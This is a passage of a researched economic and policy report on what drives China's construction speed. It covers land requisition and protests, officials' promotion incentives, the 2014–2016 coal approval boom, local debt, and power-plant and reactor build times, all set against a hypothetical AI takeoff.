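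In 1992, about a third of the delegates to the National People's Congress, which normally approves proposals almost unanimously, voted against the Three Gorges Dam or abstained. Construction began in 1994 and the last main generating unit started running in 2012, so the project was not especially quick. In 2011 the State Council acknowledged that it still had to solve urgent problems for the resettled people.

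The dam is a poor model for what China is building now. Solar farms, wind farms and power lines displace very few people per gigawatt, particularly in the deserts of the north and west. The Land Administration Law also has the State Council set compensation for large hydroelectric projects separately.

### Projects that protesters stopped

Protesters have sometimes stopped projects with powerful backers. In July 2013 officials in Jiangmen, a city in Guangdong, opened a ten-day consultation on a 37 billion yuan nuclear fuel plant backed by state-owned nuclear companies. Residents marched through the city on 12 July, and the local government cancelled the project the next day. The consultation, which was part of an assessment of the risk of unrest, had given residents the information and the occasion to organise.

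In August 2016 residents of Lianyungang, a port in Jiangsu, protested for several days because a Chinese-French project to reprocess used nuclear fuel might be built there. The local government suspended its preparatory work. This took the city out of consideration, but the companies had not yet chosen a site and could still build elsewhere.

The long halt on inland reactors is a less clear victory for the public. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, the central government stopped approving reactors. It resumed approvals on the coast in 2012 but approved none inland through 2025, even though companies had prepared sites in Hunan, Hubei and Jiangxi. One objection came from the government of Wangjiang, a county in Anhui, which asked higher authorities to stop the plant planned at Pengze, across the Yangtze in Jiangxi. Public fear probably mattered, but so did the central leadership's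 concern about an accident on a river that supplies drinking water to many millions of people.

The protesters in Jiangmen and Lianyungang had several advantages over farmers along a power line. They lived in cities, feared radiation and could gather in front of a government building. They also acted before construction, when the government could cancel with little loss. Both protests succeeded at least ten years ago, and the authorities have since tightened control over protest and online discussion. Still, a takeoff would require sites for many unfamiliar and possibly frightening facilities, and officials could not count on residents to accept all of them.

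### Eminent domain in the United States

The American equivalent of requisition is eminent domain. Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, the government may take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation", which normally means the market price. It can also give this power to private companies such as utilities. An owner who refuses to sell can dispute the taking and the price in court, but the company can often take possession before the court settles the price. A landowner can therefore delay a power line but usually can't stop it once the company has eminent domain.

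States can stop a large power line, because most such lines get eminent domain from them. The Grain Belt Express is a planned line of about 1,300 km from the windy plains of Kansas to Indiana. Kansas approved its part of the route in 2013. Missouri's regulators rejected their state's part in 2015 and again in 2017, and approved it only in 2019, after the state's supreme court overturned the second rejection. Landowners were an important political force throughout. Farm groups fought the line for years, and in 2022 Missouri's legislature raised compensation for farmland taken for later lines to 150% of its market value.

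Interstate gas pipelines don't face this obstacle. Since 1947, a federal permit for a pipeline has included the power of eminent domain along the entire route, even where a state objects. Congress could do the same for power lines without giving up independent courts or market-price compensation.

American companies rarely need eminent domain for fabs and data centers, since each needs only one site and developers can usually buy it from willing owners. More than 40 states also tightened their limits on using eminent domain for private businesses after the Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that a Connecticut city could take homes for a private development. China's provision for large-scale development permits roughly what many of these states now prohibit. This helps Chinese cities assemble huge industrial parks but makes little difference for a single fab or data center.

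### Where the speed comes from

Low compensation saves Chinese developers money but hardly any time. For a fab that costs 50 billion yuan and occupies 500 mu (33 hectares), the land would cost 19 million yuan at Minqing's rate. At the 778,000 yuan per mu that authorities received in Landesa's survey, it would cost 389 million, still under 1% of the fab's cost. China could pay villagers many times more for power lines and fabs without building fewer of them. Higher payments might also save time, since farmers satisfied with the price have less reason to protest. Only projects that displace many people, such as dams, would become much more expensive.

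Coercion saves time, though nobody has measured how much. An illegal eviction takes a day, while a lawful one through the courts can take more than half a year. The threat of eviction also makes other households more willing to sign. China obtains land faster because its officials can more easily ignore the legal procedure, and villagers have little hope of stopping them in court. Coercion alone cannot explain the difference, since eminent domain is coercive too.

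China was already building quickly when villagers' land rights were poorly documented, so clear title explains less of its speed than one might expect. In Landesa's 2011 survey, only 36.7% of households had both the contract and the certificate that the law required, and many of these documents lacked required information. A national registration campaign has since given most farming households certificates. Developers needed certainty about their own right to the land, which they got from the state.

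Getting land through a single channel probably matters most. An American line developer negotiates with hundreds or thousands of owners for the right to cross their land and needs eminent domain authority from every state along the route. In China, one company builds the line, township officials on a deadline deal with the villagers, and in many provinces the corridor doesn't have to be requisitioned. This could save years on a power line, but it would save almost no time on a data center at an existing industrial site, because an American developer can also buy such a site in a single transaction.

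## Statistical studies of why local officials build

Township officials in Minqing can earn a bonus for obtaining land on time. For the leaders of counties, cities and provinces, the bigger reward is promotion. According to a popular theory called the promotion tournament, they compete for it by producing growth and investment. A new factory or power plant adds to local output from the day construction starts, so a leader who hopes to be promoted within a few years has good reason to want one, even if it later loses money. Superiors compare leaders, so a leader whose neighbours are building has to build too.

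If the theory is right, Beijing could get local officials to build power plants and data centers by changing what it rewards. Economists and political scientists have tested the theory by matching officials' careers with economic records.

### Does growth win promotion?

Li and Zhou (2005) ran the best-known test, in *Political turnover and economic performance*. They followed the top leaders of China's provinces from 1979 to 1995 and recorded whether each one was promoted, stayed at the same rank or left office. Leaders whose provinces grew faster during their terms were more likely to win promotion and less likely to lose their posts.

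The effect was moderate. Growth one standard deviation above average, which is faster than in about five provinces out of six, raised a leader's chance of promotion by roughly a third, for example from 9% to 12% in a given year.

Later researchers often failed to find the same link. Pang, Keng and Zhang (2023), in *Does Performance Competition Impact China's Leadership Behaviour?*, compare ten studies, two of which cover three levels of government each. Counting each level separately gives 14 tests:

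| Officials | Tests | Tests that found a significant link |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Central Committee | 1 | 0 |
| Provincial leaders | 6 | 2 |
| City leaders | 5 | 1 |
| County leaders | 2 | 2 |

Only Li and Zhou's result in the comparison links provincial leaders' promotion to economic growth. The other positive result for provinces concerns the revenue a province contributed.

The Central Committee, a body of a few hundred senior officials, includes most provincial leaders. Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, estimated what determined its members' rank in the Party. They found no evidence that strong growth helped at any party congress they studied after the economic reforms began. Factional ties to top leaders helped, as did education and the revenue a leader's province collected. Building factories could therefore still help a provincial leader's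 career, since factories pay taxes.

Su and Tao (2024), in *Meritocracy or Patronage?*, reached a similar conclusion about provincial officials over a much longer period, 1978 to 2020. Growth did not improve their chances of promotion, but having worked with central leaders did. Growth and connections may also reinforce each other. Among provincial leaders, a one-standard-deviation rise in growth added 5.3 percentage points more to the chance of promotion for those with connections than for those without. If so, leaders without connections would have much less to gain from building.

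The evidence for the promotion tournament is strongest at the lowest levels of government. In *Does Performance Matter?*, Landry, Lü and Duan (2018) studied party secretaries and heads of government who took office in provinces, cities and counties between 1999 and 2007. They found that economic growth mattered more for promotion at lower ranks, even after they accounted for political connections. They argue that this suits the Party's leaders, who get capable people to run local economies while keeping potentially disloyal rivals away from the top.

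In *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021), the economist Michael Wiebe collected data on city leaders and found no sign that growth won them promotion. He also re-ran published tests and often got different results, but he mostly confirmed the link between growth and promotion at county level. The original county result and his re-run both cover 1999 to 2007, so they are weak evidence about officials today.

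Officials can also inflate their results. *The Limits of Meritocracy* examines how mayors enforced the One Child Policy, which limited most families to one child until 2015. Mayors who reported better results were more likely to win promotion, but a measure they could not manipulate did not predict promotion. Growth figures could have the same problem, because local governments long compiled their own. A power plant is harder to fake than a growth figure, but an official may get credit for building one even if nobody needs the electricity.

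The prospect of promotion probably gives county leaders a reason to build, but the evidence that it motivates provincial leaders is weak. The incentive is therefore probably stronger for county officials, who requisition land, than for provincial officials, who approve coal plants.

### What ambitious leaders build

Even if growth wins promotion, leaders may not respond by building more. Pang and colleagues point out from their fieldwork that leaders can also cultivate powerful friends or pay bribes. A leader close to the age limit for promotion may prefer a bribe because it works faster.

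Pang and colleagues therefore looked directly at leaders' behaviour, using data on city budgets and borrowing by city-owned companies from 2000 to 2015. If the tournament drove leaders, those with a realistic chance of winning should have spent and borrowed more than the others, but the researchers found no significant difference.

Studies of land, by contrast, link career incentives to urban expansion. Wang, Zhang and Zhou (2020), in *Career Incentives of City Leaders and Urban Spatial Expansion in China*, matched the leaders of 200 cities with sales of residential land from 2000 to 2011. Where a leader's career incentives were one standard deviation stronger, the city expanded 9 km further outward, 23% more than the average. An earlier version of the study, *To Build Outward or Upward* (2016), explains that selling land at the edge of the city raises money that an ambitious leader can spend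 on growth. Wang and colleagues also found that these cities used the new land less intensively. One of the three economists, Li-An Zhou, helped develop the tournament theory, but the result holds even if growth never won anyone promotion, as long as leaders believed that it might.

Farmers bear some of the consequences. When a local party secretary has one standard deviation fewer rivals for promotion, people in the area are 14% more likely to have land requisitioned.

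The two sets of findings can both be true, because city budgets pay mostly for things that a leader cannot easily change, such as teachers' salaries, while a leader has more freedom over land sales. Even so, the findings make it hard to say how much of China's construction the tournament explains.

A leader's background and time in office also seem to matter. Persson and Zhuravskaya (2015) found that party secretaries from outside a province invested more in construction than those who had risen within it. *Political Circles and Land Supply for the Service and Industrial Sectors* covers 284 cities from 2006 to 2020. In the years before 2013, when growth was the main measure of a leader's performance, mayors leased more land to service businesses early and late in their terms than in the middle. The mayors' careers explain that timing more easily than the businesses' needs do.

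### The coal boom of 2014 to 2016

Coal power offers a cleaner test of what local governments do when Beijing lets them decide. In November 2014 the central government gave provinces the authority to approve coal plants. Ren, Branstetter and colleagues (2019) used this change as a natural experiment in *Why Has China Overinvested in Coal Power?*, comparing approvals before and after it.

Power companies already had strong reasons to invest. Since the 1980s, when electricity was scarce, officials had given all coal plants in a province roughly equal running hours. They also set one electricity price for each province, high enough for nearly every plant to make a profit. In the model that Ren and colleagues built, a company keeps adding capacity until:

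capacity factor × (electricity price − running cost) = construction and financing cost + approval cost

The left side is the profit the company expects from one more unit of capacity, and the right side is what that unit costs. Financing becomes more expensive as the company invests more, so the two sides eventually become equal. If approval becomes cheaper, the company can build more before that happens.

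A new plant also takes running hours from every existing plant in the province, but its owner bears only a small part of that loss. The head of one coal plant told Ren and colleagues that if his company did not invest, others would. Under these rules, only the approval process kept companies from building far too much.

Ren and colleagues collected records of more than 300 approved projects in 30 provinces. The change was dramatic:

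| | June 2013 to October 2014 | November 2014 to March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects approved | 56 | 253 |
| Capacity approved | 57 GW | 240 GW |

Approved capacity more than quadrupled from one period to another of the same length. The wait between the environment ministry's preliminary approval and the final decision also fell by more than half. Approval used to take about as long as construction, for which the government allows about two years, so each project probably saved around a year.

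Higher expected profits from new plants also contributed to the increase, because coal had been getting cheaper since 2012 and officials were slow to lower the electricity price. After controlling for profits, running hours and the season, Ren and colleagues still estimated that each province approved about 360 megawatts (MW) more per month under the new rules than before, when the average was 120 MW. Many provinces approved nothing in most months, which can distort an ordinary average. Using a model designed for such data, the researchers estimated that the approval rate roughly tripled.

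Shanxi, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Shaanxi, all major coal producers, appear to have approved the most capacity. Beijing and Shanghai approved none. After the central government handed approvals to the provinces, each extra million tonnes of coal a province mined per month was associated with 15 MW more approved capacity per month. The average province mined about 10 million tonnes a month, which implies 150 MW a month, or 54 GW across 30 provinces in 2015. That was about a quarter of all the capacity approved that year. Before the handover, a province's coal production made no clear difference to approvals.

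Every province got the new power at the same time, so Ren and colleagues had no unaffected provinces for comparison. Other national changes in those months could account for part of the jump. In a short account for VoxEU, an economics website, they mention one such change, the NDRC's announcement in November 2015 that coal units built after March 2017 would lose their guaranteed running hours, which gave companies a reason to hurry. But this came a year after the provinces took over, so it cannot explain the approvals of early 2015. It also doesn't explain why coal-mining provinces approved so much more than others.

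Whether officials approved the plants to win promotion is less clear. New plants also supported local mines and jobs, and coal companies could lobby for them. Ren and colleagues found that provinces put local benefits ahead of national ones, but they did not test whether the officials who approved more plants had better careers.

Beijing soon reversed course, and from March 2016 it issued a series of orders to stop new coal plants. By the end of 2017 it had cancelled or suspended up to 90 GW. It left approval with the provinces but limited how much they could approve. By then the coal building had done visible damage. In 2016 grid operators turned away 17% of China's potential wind power and 20% of its solar power, partly because they had to buy a set amount of electricity from coal plants. Nearly half of all coal plants lost money in 2018, according to VoxEU.

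After power shortages in 2021, the government again encouraged new coal plants, and in 2024 companies started building about 95 GW of them, 93% of the world total, according to Carbon Brief's *Why China is still building new coal* (2025).

For an AI takeoff, the coal boom is both encouraging and worrying for Beijing. By giving up control over approvals, the central government quadrupled approved capacity within a year and a half, without new technology or new state companies. But the approvals were for coal plants, while the government was trying to shift to wind and solar, and it took more than a year to react.

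### Land sales, borrowing and investment funds

A local leader who wants to build also needs money. A 1994 tax reform gave the central government a larger share of tax revenue but left local governments with most of the spending. They filled much of the gap by selling land-use rights. Since they control the supply of land, they can release residential plots slowly and auction them at high prices. But they have often offered factories land for less than it cost to requisition and prepare. In large Chinese cities, industrial land has typically cost around a tenth as much as residential land.

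Selling land at a loss can make sense for a city. Suppose it pays villagers 40,000 yuan per mu, spends another 200,000 on roads and pipes, and sells the plot to a manufacturer for 150,000. The city loses 90,000 yuan per mu. If the factory then brings in 15,000 yuan a year in local taxes, the city recovers its money in six years, and workers who move there push up the price of the city's residential land. But if the factory closes after three years, the city never recovers its loss, and the leader who made the deal has often moved to another post by then.

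Cities also have to pay for roads and industrial parks before any land sells. Until 2015, Chinese law barred most local governments from borrowing directly, so they set up companies, called local government financing vehicles, to borrow for them. The city gives such a company land or other assets, and the company borrows against them from banks and bond investors. Lenders usually assume that the city will rescue the company if it can't repay. Borrowing this way let cities build years before the tax revenue came in, but it tied their finances to the price of land.

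A property slump began in 2021, and local governments' revenue from land sales fell from 8.7 trillion yuan that year to 4.9 trillion in 2024, then fell again in 2025. Cities therefore have much less money to subsidise factories than they did in the years that most of the promotion studies cover.

Many governments now buy shares in companies that promise to build locally, instead of giving them subsidies. They do this through investment funds, putting in public money and trying to attract private partners. By the end of 2024, Chinese governments had set up more than 2,000 such funds with a combined target of nearly 13 trillion yuan, according to the research firm Zero2IPO, although investors had committed far less. The central government has its own fund for semiconductors, whose third round in 2024 raised 344 billion yuan ($49 billion).

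Other cities want to copy Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, which rescued the electric-car maker NIO in 2020 and backed CXMT, now China's leading maker of memory chips. These successes get far more attention than the failures of cities that lost their money, some of them on fabs that never produced a chip. A fund can finance a factory quickly, but its managers answer to officials who may care more about where the factory is than whether it makes a profit.

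### Duplicated capacity and debt

Because cities have similar incentives, many of them pick the same industries. Chinese factories can make about twice as many solar panels a year as the world installs. The resulting price war has made solar power very cheap but cost manufacturers billions of dollars. Cities often keep loss-making factories running to protect jobs and tax revenue, so the surplus can last for years.

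Coal power shows how large the waste can be. Between 2010 and 2015, according to Ren and colleagues, China's total generating capacity grew by 55% while electricity consumption grew by 38%, so plants ran for fewer hours on average. Some of the surplus later proved useful because demand kept growing. In an AI takeoff, idle power plants would be the fastest source of extra electricity, and spare solar factories would also help, but idle steel mills would contribute little.

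Local governments owed more than 50 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, over a third of China's annual output. This official figure leaves out most of the debts of their financing vehicles, which the International Monetary Fund has estimated at around 60 trillion yuan. The two figures overlap a little because governments have been taking over some of the vehicles' debt.

The Finance Ministry recognises a much smaller amount, 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023, as "hidden debt", which is off-the-books borrowing that governments must repay. In November 2024 Beijing announced a 10 trillion yuan programme to replace hidden debt with official bonds, which have lower interest rates and longer terms. The swap makes a wave of defaults less likely, but it uses up borrowing that could have paid for new projects.

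Debt would probably not stop a build-out that the central government considered vital. Most of the debt is in yuan, and state-owned banks hold much of it, so Beijing could order them to wait for repayment and keep lending. Poor provinces would depend on that help. Since 2023, the central government has restricted new projects in a dozen heavily indebted regions, including Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Guizhou. Some of these regions have the cheap power that data centers need.

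### New limits on local support

The central government has also started to limit the tools local governments use to attract companies. Its Fair Competition Review Regulations, in force since August 2024, require officials to check new policies for harm to competition before adopting them. Local governments may no longer give particular companies tax breaks, subsidies or cheap land without a basis in national law or approval from the State Council. In January 2025 the State Council also told local governments not to set up investment funds to attract companies from elsewhere.

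In 2025 Chinese officials began a broader campaign against what they call "involution", competition so fierce that everyone loses. In July the leadership promised to act against disorderly price-cutting and push outdated factories out of the market. That month Xi Jinping asked officials whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. An amended competition law took effect in October, and in April 2026 the government stopped refunding value-added tax on exported solar panels. The refunds had made it easier to sell the surplus abroad.

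Investment has fallen since the campaign began. Spending on buildings, infrastructure and equipment fell 3.8% in 2025, the first annual drop in decades, although the property slump and local debt explain much of the drop. China still added a record amount of generating capacity that year. Large state-owned power companies can borrow cheaply regardless of the finances of the cities where they build, so limits on local subsidies affect them far less than they affect factories.

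Enforcement will be difficult because local officials still want investment and can hide a subsidy in a road, a purchase contract or a cheap loan. In 2014 the State Council ordered local governments to end unauthorised tax breaks, then suspended the order within six months because it threatened too many existing deals.

The 2024 regulations also make an exception that lets local governments restrict competition to protect national security or promote scientific and technological progress, if no less harmful option exists and the policy has an end date. Chip fabs and AI data centers would probably qualify, so in a takeoff Beijing could stop cities from subsidizing solar panels while still letting them compete for AI projects.

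Those cities might still build the wrong things, as the provinces did in the coal boom. A mayor gains from a large data center even if it later stands idle. Beijing could reduce the waste by choosing the sites itself or by rewarding officials only for computing power that customers use. Either change would slow construction, because Beijing would have to review more projects or officials would have to wait for customers before claiming credit.

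## Power plants: capacity statistics and construction times

Power plants are the best-documented part of the build-out because China's National Energy Administration (NEA) publishes monthly statistics on how much capacity companies connect to the grid.

The table lists these figures alongside the EIA's. The Chinese totals come from The Star and Mercom India's *China's Solar Capacity Tops 1.27 TW but Capacity Additions Drop 66%* (2026), and the American totals come from the EIA and Inside Climate News' *So Much Solar*.

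| Gigawatts added | China, 2025 | US, 2025 | China, first half of 2026 | US, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 | 27 | 72 | 11.5 |
| Wind | 119 | under 6 | about 38 | about 6 |
| Everything else except batteries | 109 | about 5 | about 49 | about 3 |
| Batteries | not included | 15 | not included | 8 |
| **Total** | **543** | **53** | **159** | **28 to 29** |

Coal and gas plants made up about 93 GW of the Chinese "everything else" in 2025, 75% more than in 2024.

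China added ten times as much capacity as the United States in 2025, but less than six times as much in the first half of 2026. The drop is larger if one compares the same months, because in the first half of 2025 China added 293 GW, thirteen times the 22 GW that Inside Climate News' *Solar and Batteries Lead US Power Plant Additions by a Lot* gives for the United States.

Chinese construction then picked up a little. Yicai reported that companies had added 250 GW by the end of September, which means they added about 91 GW in the third quarter, up from an average of 79 GW per quarter in the first half. China's total capacity at the end of October was 4,160 GW, including 1,330 GW of solar and 710 GW of wind. Solar overtook coal in July as the largest source by capacity, according to the NEA, although coal plants still produced 49.1% of the electricity in the first nine months.

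As late as July, the China Electricity Council, the power industry's association, expected China to add about 400 GW of generating capacity in 2026. In October it lowered its forecast to just over 350 GW, according to National Business Daily's *中电联：预计2026年全年新增发电装机有望超过3.5亿千瓦* (2026). American developers plan to add 86 GW in 2026, but they tend to finish less than they plan. In August 2025 they expected to complete 64 GW that year, according to the EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity will come from solar* (2025), but they completed 53 GW. If they fell short by the same proportion in 2026, they would add about 71 GW, and China would add about five times as much.

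### From capacity to output

The ratio of ten to one for 2025 compares capacity. To compare output, one can multiply each source's new capacity by its capacity factor.

For Chinese wind and solar, the capacity factor follows from official totals. China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours (kWh) in 2025, and wind and solar supplied 22% of that, or 2.33 million GWh. Their capacity grew from 1,406 to 1,840 GW during the year, so it averaged about 1,623 GW:

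2,330,000 GWh ÷ (1,623 GW × 8,760 hours) = 16.4%

Chinese coal plants produced 2.5 trillion kWh in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's coal-fired power output share falls below 50 pct for first time* (2026). Their capacity was roughly 1,270 GW, so their capacity factor was about 45%. For the remaining Chinese plants, which are mostly hydroelectric, the national average capacity factor of 36% is a close enough estimate. The American capacity factors are the EIA's for 2025, as listed in North American Clean Energy's *During the Past Year, Renewables & Battery Storage Added 61.3-GW* (2026).

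| Added in 2025 | Capacity (GW) | Capacity factor | Average output (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: wind and solar | 434 | 16.4% | 71 |
| China: coal and gas | 93 | 45% | 42 |
| China: other | 16 | 36% | 6 |
| **China: total** | **543** | | **119** |
| US: solar | 27.2 | 24.4% | 6.6 |
| US: wind | about 5.5 | 34.2% | 1.9 |
| US: gas | about 5.3 | 58.4% | 3.1 |
| US: batteries | 15 | none | 0 |
| **US: total** | **53** | | **11.6** |

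The ratio of average output is still ten to one, because two corrections cancel out. Chinese wind and solar plants have low capacity factors, partly because many panels are on roofs in the cloudy east, while many American solar farms are in deserts and tilt their panels to follow the sun. But more than a quarter of the American capacity is batteries, which only store electricity, and without them the ratio of capacity would have been 14 to one. Including American rooftop solar would lower the ratio of average output to a little over nine.

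China's additions were also larger relative to the size of its power system. They could raise China's electricity output by about 10%, while the American additions could raise US output by 2.3%.

At these capacity factors, China's new plants could produce just over 1 trillion kWh a year. Consumption grew by only about half that in 2025, to 10.4 trillion kWh, according to Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026), so older plants ran less. The American additions could produce about 0.1 trillion kWh a year, roughly enough to meet a year's growth in US demand at the 2% rate the IEA expects. Measured by growth in electricity use, China's lead is between five and six to one. Its spare output could matter for AI, since the new plants' average output of 119 GW is more than the roughly 91 GW that all Chinese computing would draw on average in 2030, according to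 the NEA forecast that Xinhua reported.

Average output also doesn't show how much power is available on windless evenings. In February the China Electricity Council expected the 400 GW of new capacity it then forecast for 2026 to add only about 100 GW of "effective" capacity, which grid operators can count on when demand peaks (Liao 2026, *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告*). By this standard, coal and gas plants matter much more than solar farms. American gas capacity grew by 6.3 GW in the year to May 2026 while coal capacity shrank by 2.2 GW, a net gain of about 4 GW. China added 93 GW in 2025, more than twenty times as much.

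Batteries can cover part of the evening peak. China had 167 GW of batteries and other new storage at the end of September 2026, 63% more than a year earlier, according to the NEA. It added about 65 GW over that year, roughly four times as much as the United States. The average Chinese installation can run at full power for only 2.6 hours, which is enough to shift solar power into the evening but not to last through a cloudy week.

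### Why solar slowed in 2026

Chinese developers connected 72 GW of solar in the first half of 2026, 66% less than a year earlier. Caixin attributed the fall to market reform and the end of a rush to finish projects before the reform.

Until mid-2025, a new solar farm could sell much of its output to the grid company at a fixed price, which was based on what coal plants in the province received. In February 2025 the NDRC and the NEA ended this arrangement for plants that started operating on or after 1 June. These plants have to sell at market prices. Each province also holds auctions in which developers can win partial protection for a limited amount of electricity. For each protected kWh, a winning developer receives:

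its own market price + (auction price − average market price for plants of the same type)

Suppose the auction price is 0.30 yuan per kWh and solar farms in the province sell for 0.20 yuan on average. A farm receives the 0.10 yuan difference on top of its own selling price, so a typical farm ends up with 0.30 yuan, and a farm with batteries that sells in the evening for 0.25 yuan ends up with 0.35. If the average market price rises above the auction price, the developer has to pay back the difference. The arrangement protects developers against a general fall in prices but still rewards them for selling when people need the electricity.

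The auctions can still produce low prices. In Shandong, a coastal province with many solar panels, the first auction in 2025 set a price of 0.225 yuan for solar, 43% below the old fixed price of 0.395. Wind farms, which also produce at night, got 0.319.

Chinese developers hurried to beat the deadline. They connected 93 GW of solar in May 2025, more than American developers plan to add from all energy sources in 2026, and then 14 GW in June. This rush makes the later drop look worse than it was. Developers connected 66% less in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, but only 30% less than in the first half of 2024, when they connected 102 GW. *China adds 14.1GW solar PV in July as renewables installations rebound* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports 14.1 GW of new solar in July 2026, about 3 GW more than in July 2025.

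The new pricing hurts solar because the panels in a province all produce at midday, when there is already too much electricity. Grid operators then curtail solar farms, refusing output the grid cannot take. Official figures put curtailment at 2% of potential solar output in 2023, 3% in 2024 and roughly 6% in the first half of 2025. In 2024, the central government raised the curtailment limit from 5% to 10% for provinces with good wind and sun, which let them connect more panels but meant that each panel sold less electricity.

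Running hours show the same problem. Wind and solar output rose 9.3% in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *China's renewable energy generation surpasses 40% of total power output* (2026), but their average capacity was about 23% higher than a year earlier, so each gigawatt produced about a tenth less. Calm or cloudy weather may explain some of the drop, but curtailment probably contributed too.

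Demand weakened as well. Sxcoal's *China 2026 H2 power demand to rise 5-6% YoY* (2026) reported that in July the China Electricity Council expected electricity consumption to grow 5% to 6% in the second half. Consumption grew only 1.6% in the third quarter, which the council blamed on a cool summer in the east and centre, typhoons, slower growth in heavy industry and an unusually high figure the year before. Coal plants produced less electricity than a year earlier in July, August and September.

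The timing suggests the price reform was the main cause. Monthly solar additions collapsed immediately after the deadline, a year before demand growth weakened. Wind additions, which the reform also affected, fell by about a quarter in the first half of 2026, while additions from all other sources rose from about 30 to 49 GW. This comparison is imperfect because builders had started many of the new coal plants years earlier. We also cannot separate the effect of the midday surplus from that of the reform, because the surplus was a reason for the reform and keeps market prices low.

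Forecasters expect the slowdown to continue through the year. BloombergNEF, an energy research company, cut its forecast for new solar capacity in China in 2026 to 243 GW, 37% below its figure for 2025, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026). BloombergNEF's figure for 2025 is 383 GW and the NEA's is 315 GW, mainly because BloombergNEF counts the panels' rated power rather than the smaller amount their equipment can feed into the grid.

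The slowdown shows that the Chinese state can slow construction as well as speed it up. Two central agencies changed how developers earn money, and within a month solar installations fell by 85%. State-owned companies build many of China's solar farms, so they evidently respond to expected profits too. Beijing could presumably restart the boom just as quickly by bringing back fixed prices, but it would have to pay for electricity that the grid might not be able to use.

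The American government is also holding back solar. In 2026 the Trump administration phased out tax credits, froze permits for clean energy and imposed tariffs that raise the cost of solar (McCarthy 2026, *Solar and storage still dominate US power plant construction*). Solar and batteries still made up more than two thirds of the capacity added in the first half of the year.

### The target for 2030

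Two thirds of the 1,500 GW that the five-year plan adds by 2030 is meant to be renewable, according to Yew and Wen. The government's plan for limiting carbon emissions sets a separate target of at least 2,800 GW of wind and solar by 2030. China had 2,040 GW in October 2026, so it needs to add about 180 GW a year to reach the target, well under half of what it added in 2025.

The targets are therefore a poor guide to how fast China could build. China reached the government's earlier 2030 target of 1,200 GW of wind and solar in 2024. If companies added as much capacity every year as they did in 2025, they would add about 2,700 GW by 2030 instead of 1,500. The factories and crews used in 2025 still exist, though some solar manufacturers will probably close if demand stays low.

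The pace will also depend on the provinces, which have a lot of freedom in how they run the new electricity markets (Carbon Brief, *China Briefing 5 February 2026*, 2026). A province that auctions a large volume at a good price will get more solar farms than one that doesn't.

### Reactors

Capacity statistics don't show how long each plant took to build. For reactors, the International Atomic Energy Agency records when builders poured the reactor's first concrete and when the plant first supplied the grid. The time between those dates is the construction time, excluding site preparation.

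| Reactor | Design | Period | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanmen 1, China | AP1000 (American) | 2009–2018 | 9.2 |
| Vogtle 3, United States | AP1000 | 2013–2023 | 10.1 |
| Taishan 1, China | EPR (French-German) | 2009–2018 | 8.6 |
| Flamanville 3, France | EPR | 2007–2024 | 17.0 |
| Fuqing 5, China | Hualong One (Chinese) | 2015–2020 | 5.6 |
| Zhangzhou 1, China | Hualong One | 2019–2024 | 5.1 |
| Shin Kori 1, South Korea | OPR-1000 (Korean) | 2006–2010 | 4.1 |
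| Shin Hanul 1, South Korea | APR-1400 (Korean) | 2012–2022 | 9.9 |

Sanmen and Vogtle are the most informative pair because they used the same new American design. The Chinese reactor took only about a year less to build, even though Sanmen had the central government's backing and faced no serious threat from the courts. The design was unfinished, so engineers had to rework it during construction, and the main coolant pumps caused long delays.

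The result differs for the French design, which took half as long to build at Taishan in China as at Flamanville in France. French builders had started very few reactors since the 1980s, and inspectors at Flamanville found faulty welds that took years to repair. Chinese builders had worked on reactors continuously. They also started Taishan two years after Flamanville and could learn from mistakes in Europe.

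China builds reactors much faster when it repeats its own designs. Fuqing 5 was the first Hualong One, but its builders had long experience with similar, older reactors. Most recent Chinese reactors of this kind have taken five to seven years.

Democracies have matched this pace under similar conditions. France built most of its reactors in about six years each during the 1970s and 1980s, when its state-owned utility repeatedly ordered the same few designs. South Korea finished Shin Kori 1 faster than any Chinese reactor in the table. But even an experienced industry can lose its speed within a few years. South Korea later needed almost ten years for Shin Hanul 1, a larger and newer design, after extra earthquake checks, a scandal over forged safety certificates for parts, and opposition from a government that wanted to phase out nuclear power.

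Costs follow a similar pattern. Shangwei Liu and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2025, found that the cost of building a gigawatt of nuclear capacity in China fell by about half during the 2000s and then stayed fairly stable, while American and French costs rose over the decades. They linked the Chinese trend partly to a switch from imported to domestic components. The state owns and finances the Chinese companies involved, so cheap loans and low wages may explain part of the gap with other countries. These factors explain the fall within China less well, because Chinese wages rose steeply during the same period.

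These advantages depend partly on the state. China can repeat designs because the central government keeps ordering reactors, about ten a year since 2022, and because a few state-owned companies build them all. France did the same under an elected government, so steady orders seem to matter more than the power to override opponents, although both help.

In any country, a reactor ordered on the first day of a fast takeoff would produce no power until the takeoff was well under way, even if it took only five years to build. Only reactors already under construction would help at the start, and China has about thirty of them, more than any other country.

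### Coal plants

Coal plants take much less time. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air and Global Energy Monitor, which jointly track Chinese coal projects from proposal to operation, counted 106 GW of new permits in 2022. Many of these projects got their permits and financing and broke ground within months. In 2025 companies brought 78 GW of coal capacity into operation, the most in about a decade.

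Most of that capacity probably came from projects provinces approved in 2022 and 2023. This suggests two to three years from permit to operation, which fits the roughly two years the government allows for construction. Some permitted plants never get built, so dividing one year's permits by a later year's completions would be misleading.

The coal boom also gives a rough idea of how long China needs to respond to a surprise. Power shortages in 2021 made the government favour coal again, and the surge of new plants arrived in 2025. Four years is quick for large power plants but would be slow in a takeoff. Developers proposed or revived another 161 GW of coal projects in 2025, Carbon Brief reported, even though existing plants were running less.

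### Causes other than state direction

Growing demand for electricity may explain as much of China's building speed as politics does. Chinese electricity use has grown quickly for decades, so a company that builds a plant can usually expect customers. Because American electricity use hardly grew between 2007 and 2020, utilities there had little reason to build except to replace old plants or meet climate targets, and workers and suppliers moved into other industries.

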